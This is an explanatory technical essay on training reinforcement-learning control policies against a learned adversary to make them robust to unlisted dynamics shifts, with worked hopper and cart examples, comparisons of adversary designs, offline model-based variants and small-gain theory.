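# Training one general adversary to make a policy robust to many unspecified shifts

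## Why the possible changes cannot all be listed

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control something by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train controllers for legged robots, robot arms and racing drones, mostly in simulation, where practice is inexpensive and a fall breaks nothing. The resulting controllers tend to be brittle, and one that performs well where it trained may fail when the floor is smoother or the load heavier. One proposed remedy, which borrows from the field of robust control, is to train the controller against an opponent, a second learned program that disturbs the environment during practice. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network as the opponent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues,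 2021) explained most directly why one general-purpose opponent might be worth having, which is that the changes a controller will meet are too many, and too little known, for anyone to prepare for each in turn.

### The hopper

The hopper is a standard test problem in which a simulated two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot must hop forward. According to Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the reference page for the current version, the *state* that the controller receives consists of eleven numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. The *action* consists of three torques, one for each hinge, applied for 0.008 seconds. The *policy* is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action from the current state. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. For the hopper, they consist of the laws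 of motion and constants such as the mass of each body part, the friction of the floor and the strength of the motors.

At each step the hopper earns one point for being upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for torque. The episode ends early if the hopper falls, which means its torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Otherwise it lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time. An episode's total reward is its *return*. In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured a public hopper policy that covers 20.3 metres and earns a return of 3,532. That return consists of 1,000 points for staying upright and about 2,540 for speed, less a few for torque.

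Training algorithms usually discount later rewards. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ = 0.99 in the experiments of Stanton and colleagues, so a reward of 1 received 100 steps later counts as 0.37. Many algorithms also learn a *critic*, written Q(s, a), which estimates the discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Training moves Q(s, a) toward the immediate reward plus γ times Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. It also moves the policy toward actions with high Q values. Every s′ comes from one simulator, so the floor friction in that simulator affects the critic's estimates and, through them, the policy.

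The *nominal environment* is the unmodified simulator. A *shift* is a difference in dynamics between it and the environment where the policy later runs, such as lower friction. When hopping, the foot drives the body forward by pushing back against the floor, and the floor can resist with a horizontal force no larger than the friction coefficient times the force pressing the foot down. If the coefficient falls by 30%, the maximum horizontal force also falls by 30%. A push that was safe in training can then make the foot slide, and the torso has a tilt margin of only 11 degrees.

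Wei and colleagues tried this on the policy with the return of 3532, which was trained with TD3, a standard algorithm. They made four changes, one at a time: a torso 20% heavier, friction 30% lower, motors 20% weaker and gravity 10% stronger. The policy stayed up in 62% of runs under one change, in none under two others and in all under the fourth. The scores probably follow the order above, in which case lower friction and weaker motors caused the two complete failures. This was one policy from one training run, but Stanton and colleagues saw the same pattern over ten runs of soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm. A high return on the nominal hopper did not carry over to a floor with less friction.

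Controllers that are not neural networks can also fail when conditions change. *ControlHarbor* mainly tests language-model agents that write controllers as short readable programs, and six of their hopper programs reached returns between 3277 and 3515. All six failed in every one of 16 runs on the low-friction floor, but their results varied a good deal under the other changes. Two of the programs differed in ways that their nominal returns could not have shown. The one with a return of 3328 kept going in every run under stronger gravity, whereas the one with a return of 3450 failed in every run under all four changes.

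### The argument from enumeration

The natural remedy is to put slippery floors into the training. That helps on slippery floors, and then somebody has to think about heavier torsos, weaker motors and whatever comes next. The enumeration argument holds that this process has no satisfactory end. It goes in four steps:

1. To prepare a policy for a particular shift, a designer must first think of the shift and put it on a list.
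2. Each item on the list needs a simulator that reproduces it, since the policy has to practise under it.
3. Each item also needs a defence, for instance a policy trained for that item, along with some way of telling at run time which policy the situation calls for.
4. Deployment brings shifts that nobody put on the list.

Pinto and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simulated two-legged walker that trains on carpet and must later walk on ice. They considered listing the parameters that might differ, such as mass and friction, and learning an ensemble of policies for the possible variations. They rejected this approach mainly because there are too many parameters. "Explicit consideration of all possible parameters" is infeasible, they wrote, whether the differences are between simulation and reality or between training and test.

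Four years later, Stanton and colleagues put more weight on ignorance. They argued that most shifts in real deployments are hard to specify accurately at training time because they lie in the future, so it is impractical to "enumerate every possible shift and construct a specific, corresponding defense". They criticized earlier work on adversarial training on the same grounds, since researchers had typically fixed the form of the disturbance beforehand and then tested the policy against that same form. They also did not allow the policy to keep learning after deployment or the designer to simulate the test shifts during training.

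*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives a list of what engineers commonly vary, which yields ten parameters: mass, inertia, centre of mass, friction, actuator strength, actuator delay, sensor bias, sensor noise, observation latency and outside pushes. If each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, distinct environments. Stanton and colleagues trained each hopper policy for three million steps. At that rate, training one policy per environment would take about 7,400 years of simulated hopping, and an eleventh parameter would multiply that time by five.

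Varying one parameter at a time would take only 41 environments, including the nominal one, but it would miss shifts that occur together. A robot that has been outdoors for a year may have both worn feet and weakened motors. In *RobustRLlib*, a benchmark of methods for making policies robust, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined several shifts in two tasks, including the hopper. The combination did more harm than any single shift in it and reduced even the strongest methods they tested to less than half of their nominal score.

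### Random sampling, and the list it still needs

A designer does not have to visit the whole grid. They can instead train one policy and draw the parameters at random from chosen ranges at the start of each episode. This method, called *domain randomization*, is the usual practice in robotics. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) write μ for the list of parameters and ρ for the distribution from which the simulator draws them. Training maximizes the average return over draws of μ from ρ, and the number of episodes needed for a decent estimate of an average does not grow with the number of grid cells. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters for a robot arm that pushes a puck across a table. A grid with only two values for each parameter would have about 4 × 10²⁸ cells, but their training took roughly eight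 hours on a cluster of 100 cores.

The third step of the argument therefore fails as it stands, because one policy can serve for many items and the count of 9,765,625 does not prevent training it. The count still matters, though, because an average gives little weight to rare combinations. If the range of each of ten parameters is divided into five equally likely parts, a random draw lands in any given combination on average once in 9,765,625 episodes. Peng and colleagues used about 100 million steps in episodes of 100 steps, or about a million episodes. With ten parameters, a million episodes would have missed most of the combinations. A policy could fail badly in some of them without much effect on its average performance. Pinto and colleagues objected to averaging for this reason, calling it risk-neutral, and noted that it also assumes a known distribution over the parameters.

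Before randomization can sample changes, people have to decide which quantities may vary and by how much. Peng and colleagues chose, before training, to let each link of the arm weigh between a quarter and four times its default mass, to let joint damping range from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and to let the table stand between 73 and 77 centimetres high. When they left out single items, such as variation in the timing of actions, the policy succeeded much less often on the real arm. Stanton and colleagues object that the method relies on knowledge of the particular task, which may be missing. This knowledge also does not carry over from one field to another. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which applies randomization to language-model agents that operate software tools, needed an entirely different list, with garbled text and temporary server errors in place of friction and sensor noise.

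Roboticists who rely on randomization acknowledge its limits. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) notes that it protects mainly against variations within the distribution the designer chose, that the real machine may lie outside that distribution, and that results can depend heavily on the chosen parameters and ranges. Making every range very wide is a poor solution because a policy that must handle very different machines tends to become cautious on all of them, including the nominal one. Automatic versions of the method widen the ranges as the policy improves, which removes some of the guesswork about values. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that these versions still vary only the parameters someone selected.

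### Unknown values and unknown kinds

Randomizing a simulator's parameters can account for an unknown parameter value, but not for an effect the simulator leaves out. Suppose the simulator computes the next state as f(s, a; μ), where μ is the set of parameters being randomized. If the designer knows that friction matters but not how slippery the floor will be, some value of μ makes the simulator right, and a wide enough range will contain it. If the real machine does something for which f has no term, no value of μ makes the simulator right.

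*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of how simulators differ from the world, makes nearly the same distinction, between wrong parameter values and missing or simplified physics. The wrong values include masses, friction and inertia, which are hard to measure and change over time. The list of missing or simplified physics is longer. Robot limbs bend and vibrate under load, while most simulators treat them as rigid. Joints have play in them, parts wear, and motors behave differently when hot. Motor torque also depends on battery voltage, which sags when the robot accelerates hard, by an amount that varies with the battery's temperature, age and recent use. Randomizing motor strength once per episode covers a robot that is weak all the time, but not one that loses torque during hard acceleration, when it needs torque most.

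Such omissions have mattered in practice. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for which randomizing the dynamics was not enough until engineers built a better model of its motors. But an unlisted change is harmless if its effects resemble those of something on the list. Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, which was not on their list, and the arm still succeeded about as often. The packet made the puck slide more easily and shifted its contact with the table, and a policy used to a very wide range of friction could apparently handle this. That somewhat weakens the case against relying on a list. The same assumption makes a general adversary plausible, because disturbances of one kind may stand in for changes of another.

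A *held-out shift* is a shift used for testing that was never simulated in training. Stanton and colleagues, following Pinto and colleagues, test on scaled masses and scaled friction. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the same two hopper parameters, torso mass and friction, to avoid any suspicion of picking favourable ones. These shifts are new to the policy, but the experimenter already knows about them, because each one changes a number that the simulator already contains. Tests of this type therefore measure robustness to unknown values of known parameters, and a further inference is needed to claim robustness to changes that nobody foresaw.

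### Accidents, attacks, and faulty sensors

The argument that the possible changes cannot all be listed concerns accidental shifts. Stanton and colleagues consider contacts that wear smooth, which lowers friction, and a robot working under water or on another planet, which they imitate by changing its mass. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes deployment conditions as a probability distribution over environments that may or may not depend on the policy. An attacker makes the distribution depend on the policy by studying it and targeting its weak points, whereas a floor wears smooth whatever the policy's weaknesses are. Adversarial training for natural shifts therefore prepares a policy for an attacker it will probably never meet. Whether that is prudent or wasteful depends on how much ordinary performance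 the policy loses as a result.

Schott and colleagues also separate changes in the dynamics from changes in the observations. If the hopper's tilt sensor reads three degrees too high, the body is unaffected, and the error does harm only if it changes the policy's action. On a slippery floor, the same action leads to a different next state, and every state after that differs too. Motors that deliver 80% of the commanded torque also count as a change in the dynamics, not a third type, because from the policy's side they replace f(s, a) with f(s, 0.8a). Chen and colleagues use a finer division, with separate entries for actions, rewards, delays and the appearance or goal of the task, and they caution that robustness to one source of change need not extend to another. In their combined tests, changes in the dynamics did the most damage. The enumeration argument and the remedy that Pinto and Stanton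 proposed both concern the dynamics.

### One adversary in place of the list

The remedy relies on an observation that Pinto and colleagues took from robust control: an error in the model acts on the system like an extra force. High friction, for example, acts like a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. If many different shifts act as disturbances of this type, a designer can stop listing shifts and let a learned adversary search for harmful disturbances. This *general adversary* earns reward when the policy's return falls, and it does not imitate friction, mass or any other specific factor. A *perturbation budget*, written ε, limits how hard it may push at each step, since an adversary without a limit could prevent the policy from learning anything. The policy trains to get the highest return it can against this adversary. In principle this deals with both weaknesses of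 random sampling, because the adversary searches for the rare harmful cases and nobody has to name them. However, Stanton and colleagues note that even a perfect solution guarantees worst-case performance only for shifts the adversary can produce, so somebody must still decide what it can act on and how large ε should be. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) objects to robust reinforcement learning in general because committing in advance to a set of possible dynamics already assumes some knowledge of the shift. It proposes that a policy should instead detect unfamiliar dynamics and stop.

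## How one adversary is trained against the policy

Training with a general adversary turns a control problem into a game between two players. At each step both players receive the current state s. The policy π chooses an action a, the adversary ν chooses a disturbance b, and the simulator computes the next state from all three, s′ = f(s, a, b). The policy then receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. Because the two rewards always cancel, the game is *zero-sum*: a step that earns the hopper 3.5 points costs its adversary 3.5. If R(π, ν) stands for the policy's expected return, *minimax training* looks for the policy that attains

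max over π of ( min over ν of R(π, ν) ),

which is the highest return any policy can secure when the adversary does its worst.

Pinto and colleagues set up the game in this form. Its solution is an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The computation needed to find it exactly grows exponentially with the number of possible actions, and torques vary continuously, so in practice the two players improve by small steps, usually in turn. With neural networks, these steps are not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

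### Why the adversary has a limit and keeps learning

The adversary's perturbation budget sets how pessimistic the training is. If the budget were unlimited, the adversary could topple the hopper whatever torques the policy chose, and every action would lead to about the same low return. If the budget is zero, training reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Pinto and colleagues explain adversarial training in terms of percentiles of the policy's return. The return varies with the conditions the policy meets, and a cautious designer might train only on the worst tenth of those conditions. An earlier method did this by sampling many values of friction and mass and keeping only the episodes with the lowest returns. An adversary instead pushes episodes toward low returns directly, and a stronger adversary pushes them toward a lower percentile.

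The adversary also has to keep learning. If it always pushed the foot backward, the hopper would learn to brace against backward pushes, and a forward push could still knock it over. An adversary that learns will switch to forward pushes once backward ones stop working. But each player then trains against an opponent that keeps changing. According to *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), this kind of training often becomes unstable or oscillates, and the resulting robustness can be narrow.

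The game does not specify what b does. Researchers have applied b to the robot's body, its motor commands and the next state.

### Forces on the body

Pinto and colleagues let the adversary push on chosen points of the simulated body. Their algorithm is a loop:

1. Give both networks random weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and run a batch of episodes in which both players act. Improve the policy using the states, its own actions and the rewards r. Do this a set number of times.
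3. Hold the policy fixed and run new episodes, again with both players acting. Improve the adversary using the states, its own pushes and the rewards −r. Do this a set number of times.
4. Go back to step 2.

Training ran for 500 rounds on most tasks and 100 on the easiest, balancing a pole on a cart. Both players were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained with trust region policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can change a network's behaviour. The algorithm needs no modification because, for each player, the opponent is part of the environment.

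The hopper's adversary applies a two-component force to the foot. The adversary of a two-legged walker applies one to each foot, so it chooses four numbers per step. The adversary of the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, chooses six because it also applies a force to the torso. A swimming robot's adversary applies a three-component force at the robot's centre, and the adversary of a pole on a cart applies a two-component force at the middle of the pole.

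These choices draw on knowledge of the task. Pinto and colleagues present this as an advantage because a designer can aim the adversary at a body's weak points. But restricting where the adversary can push also limits which shifts it can imitate. A horizontal force on the hopper's foot acts much like a change in friction. A heavier torso acts like a steady downward force on the torso, but this adversary can't push there, so it would have to imitate the added weight less directly, through forces on the foot.

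In this design, the simulator computes the physical effect of each disturbance, so if a push tips the hopper, the policy has to recover from the resulting position. The policy therefore gets practice in states it would seldom reach undisturbed. The drawback is the extra simulation, since the episodes in step 3 improve only the adversary. If the policy's and adversary's turns are equally long, half of the simulation goes to training the adversary.

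Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, identify the same inefficiency in training against false sensor readings. They point out that the mutual dependence of the policy and the adversary also hinders *off-policy* learning, which reuses stored experience from earlier versions of the policy. Because one player's gain is the other's equal loss, they use the evaluation of the policy for the adversary too, so the adversary needs no episodes of its own.

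### Interference with the motors

Pinto and colleagues considered giving the adversary the same controls as the policy, and dismissed the idea as naive. They compared it to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, took up this arrangement and made it precise in two ways. In both, the adversary chooses an action b of the same kind as the policy's a, and a number α between 0 and 1 sets its share of control:

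- In the *noisy* version, the robot executes the blend (1 − α)a + αb at every step.
- In the *probabilistic* version, the robot executes a with probability 1 − α and b with probability α.

Tessler and colleagues settled on α = 0.1. Suppose the policy commands a torque of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the adversary chooses −1. In the noisy version, the motor delivers 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35. In the probabilistic version, it delivers 0.5 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Since a hopper step lasts 0.008 seconds, the adversary takes over the motors about 12 times a second, usually for a single step. They compare the probabilistic version to sudden shoves, and the noisy version to a constant opposing force, such as the effect of extra weight.

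The two versions are different games, as a toy problem from their proofs shows. It has a single state, and the reward is the square of the executed action, so the policy wants that action to be far from zero in either direction. Take α = 0.1 in the noisy version. If the policy always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, the executed action is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the policy instead picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the adversary must choose b without seeing the pick, the average reward is 0.81 + 0.01b². This never falls below 0.81, so the policy gains by being unpredictable. In the probabilistic version, the average reward is 0.9a² + 0.1b². Each player controls its own term, so the policy can always play 1 and lose nothing by being predictable.

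This separation makes the probabilistic game easier to solve. Tessler and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm converges to the equilibrium for problems with finitely many states. They describe their neural-network version of both games as a heuristic. It extends DDPG, an algorithm that trains a critic together with a policy network that outputs one definite action for each state. They add an adversary network and use a single critic, Q, to estimate the return of the two players acting together. The policy is updated to raise Q, and the adversary to lower it. The policy gets ten updates for each adversary update in the probabilistic version, and one in the noisy version. Because both networks output definite actions, the noisy version cannot find solutions that require players to randomize their actions.

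The simulator ordinarily executes the disturbed action, so the policy's experience includes the consequences. Tessler and colleagues also tried collecting experience with the policy alone and using the adversary only in the calculations that update the networks. With this change, the noisy version kept most of its benefit, but the probabilistic version did not.

With an action adversary, the designer doesn't have to choose where to push. But the adversary can act only through the motors, and no combination of the hopper's three joint torques is equivalent to a sideways force on the foot. Tessler and colleagues accept this limit in exchange for having only one number to set.

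### A small change to the next state

Stanton and colleagues let the adversary change the next state, s′, directly. Their adversary is a function δ(s, a) that outputs one number for each entry of the state, and the algorithm adds these numbers to s′. In principle this can represent any small change in the dynamics, because a change in the dynamics only changes which s′ follows a given s and a.

They built it into soft actor-critic, which stores past transitions (s, a, r, s′) in a buffer and trains on random batches of them, here 100 at a time. Three functions learn together, each by reducing its own loss:

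- **Critic:** the average of [ Q(s, a) − r − γ Q̂(s′ + δ, a′) ]²
- **Policy:** the average of 0.2 log π(a | s) − Q(s, a)
- **Adversary:** the average of Q(s′ + δ, a′)

In the critic's and adversary's losses, a′ is the action the policy would take in the altered state s′ + δ. Q̂ is a slowly updated copy of the critic that stabilizes learning. The logarithm in the policy's loss discourages the policy from becoming too predictable early on. Without δ, the critic's and policy's losses would be those of standard soft actor-critic.

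The disturbance δ enters the critic's *target*, the quantity r + γ Q̂(s′ + δ, a′) toward which training moves Q(s, a). The policy's loss does not contain δ, so the adversary affects the policy only by changing the critic's value estimates for the policy's actions. As the losses are written, the simulator runs the policy's own action and the buffer keeps the true next state, so δ never physically disturbs the hopper.

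| Design | What the simulator runs during training | What the learner's estimates of return use | Limit on the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | The policy's torques plus an outside force | Rewards from the disturbed episodes | Maximum force |
| Tessler and colleagues | A blend of both players' torques, or one player's at random | Transitions that follow the disturbed action | Share of control, α = 0.1 |
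| Stanton and colleagues | The policy's torques only | The stored next state plus δ | Length of δ, at most about 0.0067 |

The action and the value in the target both come from s′ + δ, as if the body had really moved there. This differs from a faulty sensor, where the policy would choose a′ from s′ + δ while the body remained in s′, and the target would contain Q̂(s′, a′). The state s′ + δ may not be physically possible. A force on the foot always produces a state that the simulator can reach, but an arbitrary δ could put the foot slightly inside the floor or give a joint a speed that does not fit its motion. Keeping δ very small limits this problem.

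Stanton and colleagues preferred a linear adversary, in which each entry of δ is a weighted sum of the entries of s and a. For the hopper, the adversary takes in 14 numbers and outputs 11, so it needs 154 weights, or 165 with constant terms. The policy network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, has about 70,000. The weighted sums can be any size, so the algorithm then *projects* δ onto the allowed region, a ball of radius ε. If the length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds ε, the algorithm scales δ down to length ε without changing its direction.

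The limit ε on the size of δ is exp(−5), about 0.0067. The algorithm rescales each entry of the state by its running mean and variance, so ε is measured in standard deviations. If the torso's height had a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a δ of this size applied only to height would move the torso by two thirds of a millimetre. Spread evenly over all eleven entries, it would move each by about 0.2% of a standard deviation.

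Stanton and colleagues trained two adversaries and picked one at random at the start of each episode, presumably to supply δ for that episode's updates. This small *adversary population* is a precaution against cycling, in which the policy and a single adversary keep adapting to each other by repeating the same sequence of strategies.

### One update in numbers

Suppose the state had only two entries and the linear adversary produced (0.02, −0.01) for some stored transition. This vector's length is √(0.0004 + 0.0001) = 0.0224, more than three times the limit of 0.0067. The projection multiplies the vector by 0.0067/0.0224, or about 0.30, which gives δ = (0.0060, −0.0030).

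Suppose the stored reward is 3.5, about what the good hopper policy described earlier earns per step. With γ = 0.99, earning 3.5 at every step forever is worth 3.5/(1 − 0.99) = 350. Suppose the critic has learned this, so that Q(s, a) and Q̂(s′, a′) are both 350. Without an adversary, the target is 3.5 + 0.99 × 350 = 350, so the critic's estimate stays the same.

Suppose that near s′ the critic's value falls by 100 per unit of the first entry and rises by 50 per unit of the second. The disturbance lowers the value by about 100 × 0.0060 + 50 × 0.0030 = 0.75, to 349.25. The target becomes 3.5 + 0.99 × 349.25 ≈ 349.26, and the update moves Q(s, a) down toward it.

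That is a drop of only 0.2%, but the same thing happens at every step, and each target rests on an estimate that earlier updates have already lowered. If the slope were this steep throughout the run, the estimate would settle near 275, a loss of about a fifth. Where the value is flat, the adversary has almost no effect and the estimate stays at 350.

The size of the loss thus depends on how sharply the value changes near the states that the policy visits, so the disturbance affects which actions the policy learns to prefer. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 350 that is close to a fall, where the value can drop by 500 per unit of disturbance, and another leads to a safer state worth 348, where it can drop by only 50. Ordinary training favours the first action. Under the worst disturbance of length 0.0067, the first state is worth about 346.6 and the second about 347.7, so training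 favours the second action instead. The policy learns to avoid places where a small error would greatly reduce the value, whether the error comes from friction, mass or anything else.

In this example δ points down the slope of the critic's value, which is the most harmful direction when ε is small. One could therefore compute δ from the critic at each step instead of learning an adversary. Attacks on image classifiers work similarly, and the simplest one that Schott and colleagues describe takes a single step along the gradient. Stanton and colleagues tried computing δ from the critic but got more consistent results from the linear adversary. They guess that the critic is a biased estimate of the true return, so its steepest slopes may show where the critic is unreliable rather than where the hopper is in danger. The linear adversary may do better because, with at most a few hundred weights,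 it cannot follow every local error in the critic.

Stanton and colleagues suggested replacing the fixed ball with a limit that varies. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) develops a version of this idea that adjusts the strength of the disturbance to the estimated risk of the current state. Many soft actor-critic programs train two critics and use the lower estimate to avoid overestimating values. Adversarial training can make the critics disagree strongly, which makes the lower estimate too low, so the method adds a penalty to keep the critics consistent.

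### When the adversary is a learned model

All three designs require a simulator, or at least a robot that can keep practising. *Offline* reinforcement learning has only a fixed set of recorded transitions. One approach is to fit a model of the dynamics to the recordings and train the policy inside the model. The policy then tends to exploit the model's errors, for example by learning a way of hopping that works in the model only because the recordings contain nothing like it.

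Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, made the model itself the adversary. The policy maximizes its return, as before, while the model changes its predictions to lower that return but must continue to fit the recordings. The model's loss has two terms:

λ × (the policy's expected return in the model) − (the average log-probability that the model gives to the recorded transitions).

Reducing the second term makes the model fit the data, while reducing the first makes it predict worse outcomes for the policy. To reduce the first term, the algorithm samples a next state s′ from the model and compares r + γV(s′) with Q(s, a), where V(s′) is the critic's value for that state. If Q(s, a) is 350 and r + γV(s′) is 340, the sampled outcome is worse than the critic's estimate, so the update raises its probability under the model.

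Training first fits the model to the data in the ordinary way, then alternates between updating the policy and the model, as in the algorithm of Pinto and colleagues. In each round, the model generates simulated runs of two or five steps from recorded states, soft actor-critic improves the policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated transitions, and the model takes an adversarial training step. The weight λ on the adversarial objective is only 0.0003, so the recorded data dominate wherever they are available.

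Stanton's adversary has the same small budget everywhere, whereas Rigter's has almost none where data are plentiful and a large one where they are absent. Rigter's adversary therefore protects the policy where the present dynamics are poorly known. If a floor that appears in thousands of recordings later wears smooth, the policy will have had little practice with the new friction, because the data held the model to the old friction throughout training. The method has the same minimax form as the other designs but addresses a different problem from the one in the enumeration argument.

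How much the adversarial training contributes is not entirely clear. On twelve standard datasets of simulated runners, hoppers and walkers, Rigter and colleagues report a total score of 826, against 694 with λ set to zero. But they got the 826 by choosing the best of three settings for each dataset after seeing the results, and one of the three was λ = 0. When they chose the settings without looking at the results and ran the training again, the total was 786, still considerably higher than 694.

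Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, then varied λ and found almost no usable range. On the half-cheetah dataset that they describe in detail, values up to 0.005 made no clear difference to the critic's estimates. At 0.05 and 0.1 the estimates diverged to very large negative numbers, and at 0.1 training collapsed. Their replacement method looks much like the design of Stanton and colleagues. It samples points within a distance ξ of a recorded next state, finds the one with the lowest value, and trains the model to predict states with about that value. The radius ξ therefore controls the pessimism directly. Matching values alone would let the model predict physically unrealistic states, so a second part of the method keeps the predictions close to the recorded motion.

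*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the alternating updates in Rigter's method, which improve the policy as if the model were fixed, although the worst model depends on the policy and will change in response. The paper treats the policy as a leader and the model as a follower, and adds a correction to the policy's update that estimates how the worst model would change if the policy changed. This correction requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for neural networks, and much of the paper is about reducing that computation. The method also adjusts its counterpart of λ during training to keep the model within a set distance of the one that best fits the data. The models within that distance form an *uncertainty set*, the set of dynamics over which training measures worst-case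 return.

*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does without a learned adversary. It fits several models to the same recordings and, for each state and action, uses whichever model gives the lowest target for the critic. Where there are many recordings, the models agree and the choice hardly matters, but elsewhere they diverge and the lowest target can be very pessimistic. The method scored 115 against 50 for Rigter's method on recordings of an expert hopper, but 75 against 78 on those of a mediocre half-cheetah. These scores come from unchanged environments, so they measure how well a method copes with limited data and are only weak evidence of how it would handle later shifts.

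*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) instead keeps a separate second player, which takes turns with the policy to generate imaginary runs inside the model. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* leaves a trained policy unchanged. While the robot is running, it searches for small disturbances that would make the learned model's predictions worse, then picks an action that holds up against them. This needs no further training, but the search has to be fast. It would have 8 milliseconds per action to control a real hopper at the simulated one's pace.

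## Which shifts an adversary can stand in for, in theory

Minimax training guarantees a policy's worst-case return, as Stanton and colleagues note, but only under shifts that the adversary could have produced. Let f be the nominal dynamics and f′ the dynamics that the policy meets later. The adversary could have produced f′ if

f′(s, a) − f(s, a) = δ(s, a), where the length of δ(s, a) is at most ε,

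for every state and action that can occur. The proof is one step long. If the condition holds, f′ was among the adversary's options, and the lowest return over all the options cannot be higher than the return under any one of them. It makes no difference why f′ departs from f. Worn feet, a heavier torso and a change that nobody has thought of are all covered if what they add to the next state is small enough.

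The guarantee therefore holds only if training solves the game, which neural networks may fail to do, and the shift fits inside the budget. Even then, minimax training guarantees only that no other policy has a higher minimum reward across the shifts in the budget. Suppose adversarial training produces a policy that never earns less than 275, and it earns 290 on the slippery floor it actually encounters. An ordinary policy might have earned 300 there, in which case adversarial training would have lowered the reward even though the guarantee held.

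The formula that Stanton and colleagues optimize is also a little narrower than the guarantee. It applies δ to one transition, then values the result with Q, which they define as the return in the nominal environment, whereas a worn floor is slippery at every step. Their algorithm mostly fixes this because δ enters every target. But it still trains on states from undisturbed simulation, and a robot on a worn floor may spend its time in other states.

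### A cart with a budget of 0.04

A cart on a straight track shows what fits inside a budget. At each step of 0.05 seconds, its velocity v changes to

v′ = v + 0.05 × (F − cv) / m,

where F is the motor's force, c the drag and m the mass. Take v = 1, F = 2, c = 0.1 and m = 1. The next velocity is then 1 + 0.05 × 1.9 = 1.095. Changing the cart changes that number, and the difference is the disturbance an adversary would need.

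| Change to the cart | Next velocity | Equivalent disturbance | Within a budget of 0.04? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.095 | 0 | – |
| Mass 1.5 instead of 1 | 1.063 | −0.032 | Yes |
| Drag 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 1.075 | −0.020 | Yes |
| Both of these | 1.050 | −0.045 | No |
| Motor reversed | 0.895 | −0.200 | No |

A budget of 0.04 is large enough to cover the heavier cart and the cart with more drag, even though the adversary was given no information about mass or drag. It is slightly too small to cover the cart that has both more mass and more drag.

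These figures hold for one velocity and one force. In general, the extra drag amounts to a disturbance of −0.02v, which exceeds the budget once the cart moves faster than 2. The extra mass amounts to −(F − 0.1v)/60, which exceeds the budget when the net force is above 2.4. Whether the budget covers a given physical change therefore depends on how fast the cart is moving and how hard it is pushed. The guarantee requires the condition to hold everywhere the policy takes the cart, so a designer must know something about the shift to check it.

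A general adversary can't stand in for the reversed motor at any useful budget. It would need a budget of 0.20, which would ruin the training. If the motor's greatest force is 2, the motor can change the velocity by about 0.1 per step, and an adversary with a budget of 0.1 can cancel that entirely. With a budget of 0.20, the adversary can push the cart backward whatever the policy does, so the policy has nothing to learn. A designer who had thought of a reversed motor could add it to a simulator by flipping one sign, and a policy with memory could detect the reversal by running the motor briefly and observing which way the cart moved.

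The budget of 0.04 also allows disturbances that no mass or drag could cause. A cart at rest with its motor off stays at rest whatever its mass or drag, but the adversary can add 0.04 to its velocity at every step, as a wind with a force of 0.8 would. Some of these extra disturbances are useful. If the units are metres and seconds, they cover a track that slopes by up to about 4.7 degrees, without anyone having to specify slopes. But the adversary can also reverse the direction of its push at every step, and the policy must prepare for that as well.

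### The small-gain theorem

Pinto and colleagues treat a wrong model as a correct model plus a disturbance. This idea comes from *H-infinity control*, a branch of control theory concerned with worst-case disturbances. Morimoto and Doya brought it into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, and Stanton and colleagues credit the 2005 journal version with first proposing adversarial reinforcement learning.

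In H-infinity control, the designer measures how strongly a controlled system amplifies disturbances. Let g be the largest possible ratio of the total size of the resulting errors to the total size of the disturbance. A model error creates a feedback loop around this system. For example, the extra drag on the cart turns the cart's velocity v into a disturbance of −0.02v, which in turn changes the velocity. By the *small-gain theorem*, the loop stays stable if the model error's output is always smaller in size than 1/g times its input, because any signal then shrinks as it goes around the loop. The designer only needs to know how large the model error can be, not what it is. A controller with a smaller g tolerates larger model errors of every kind.

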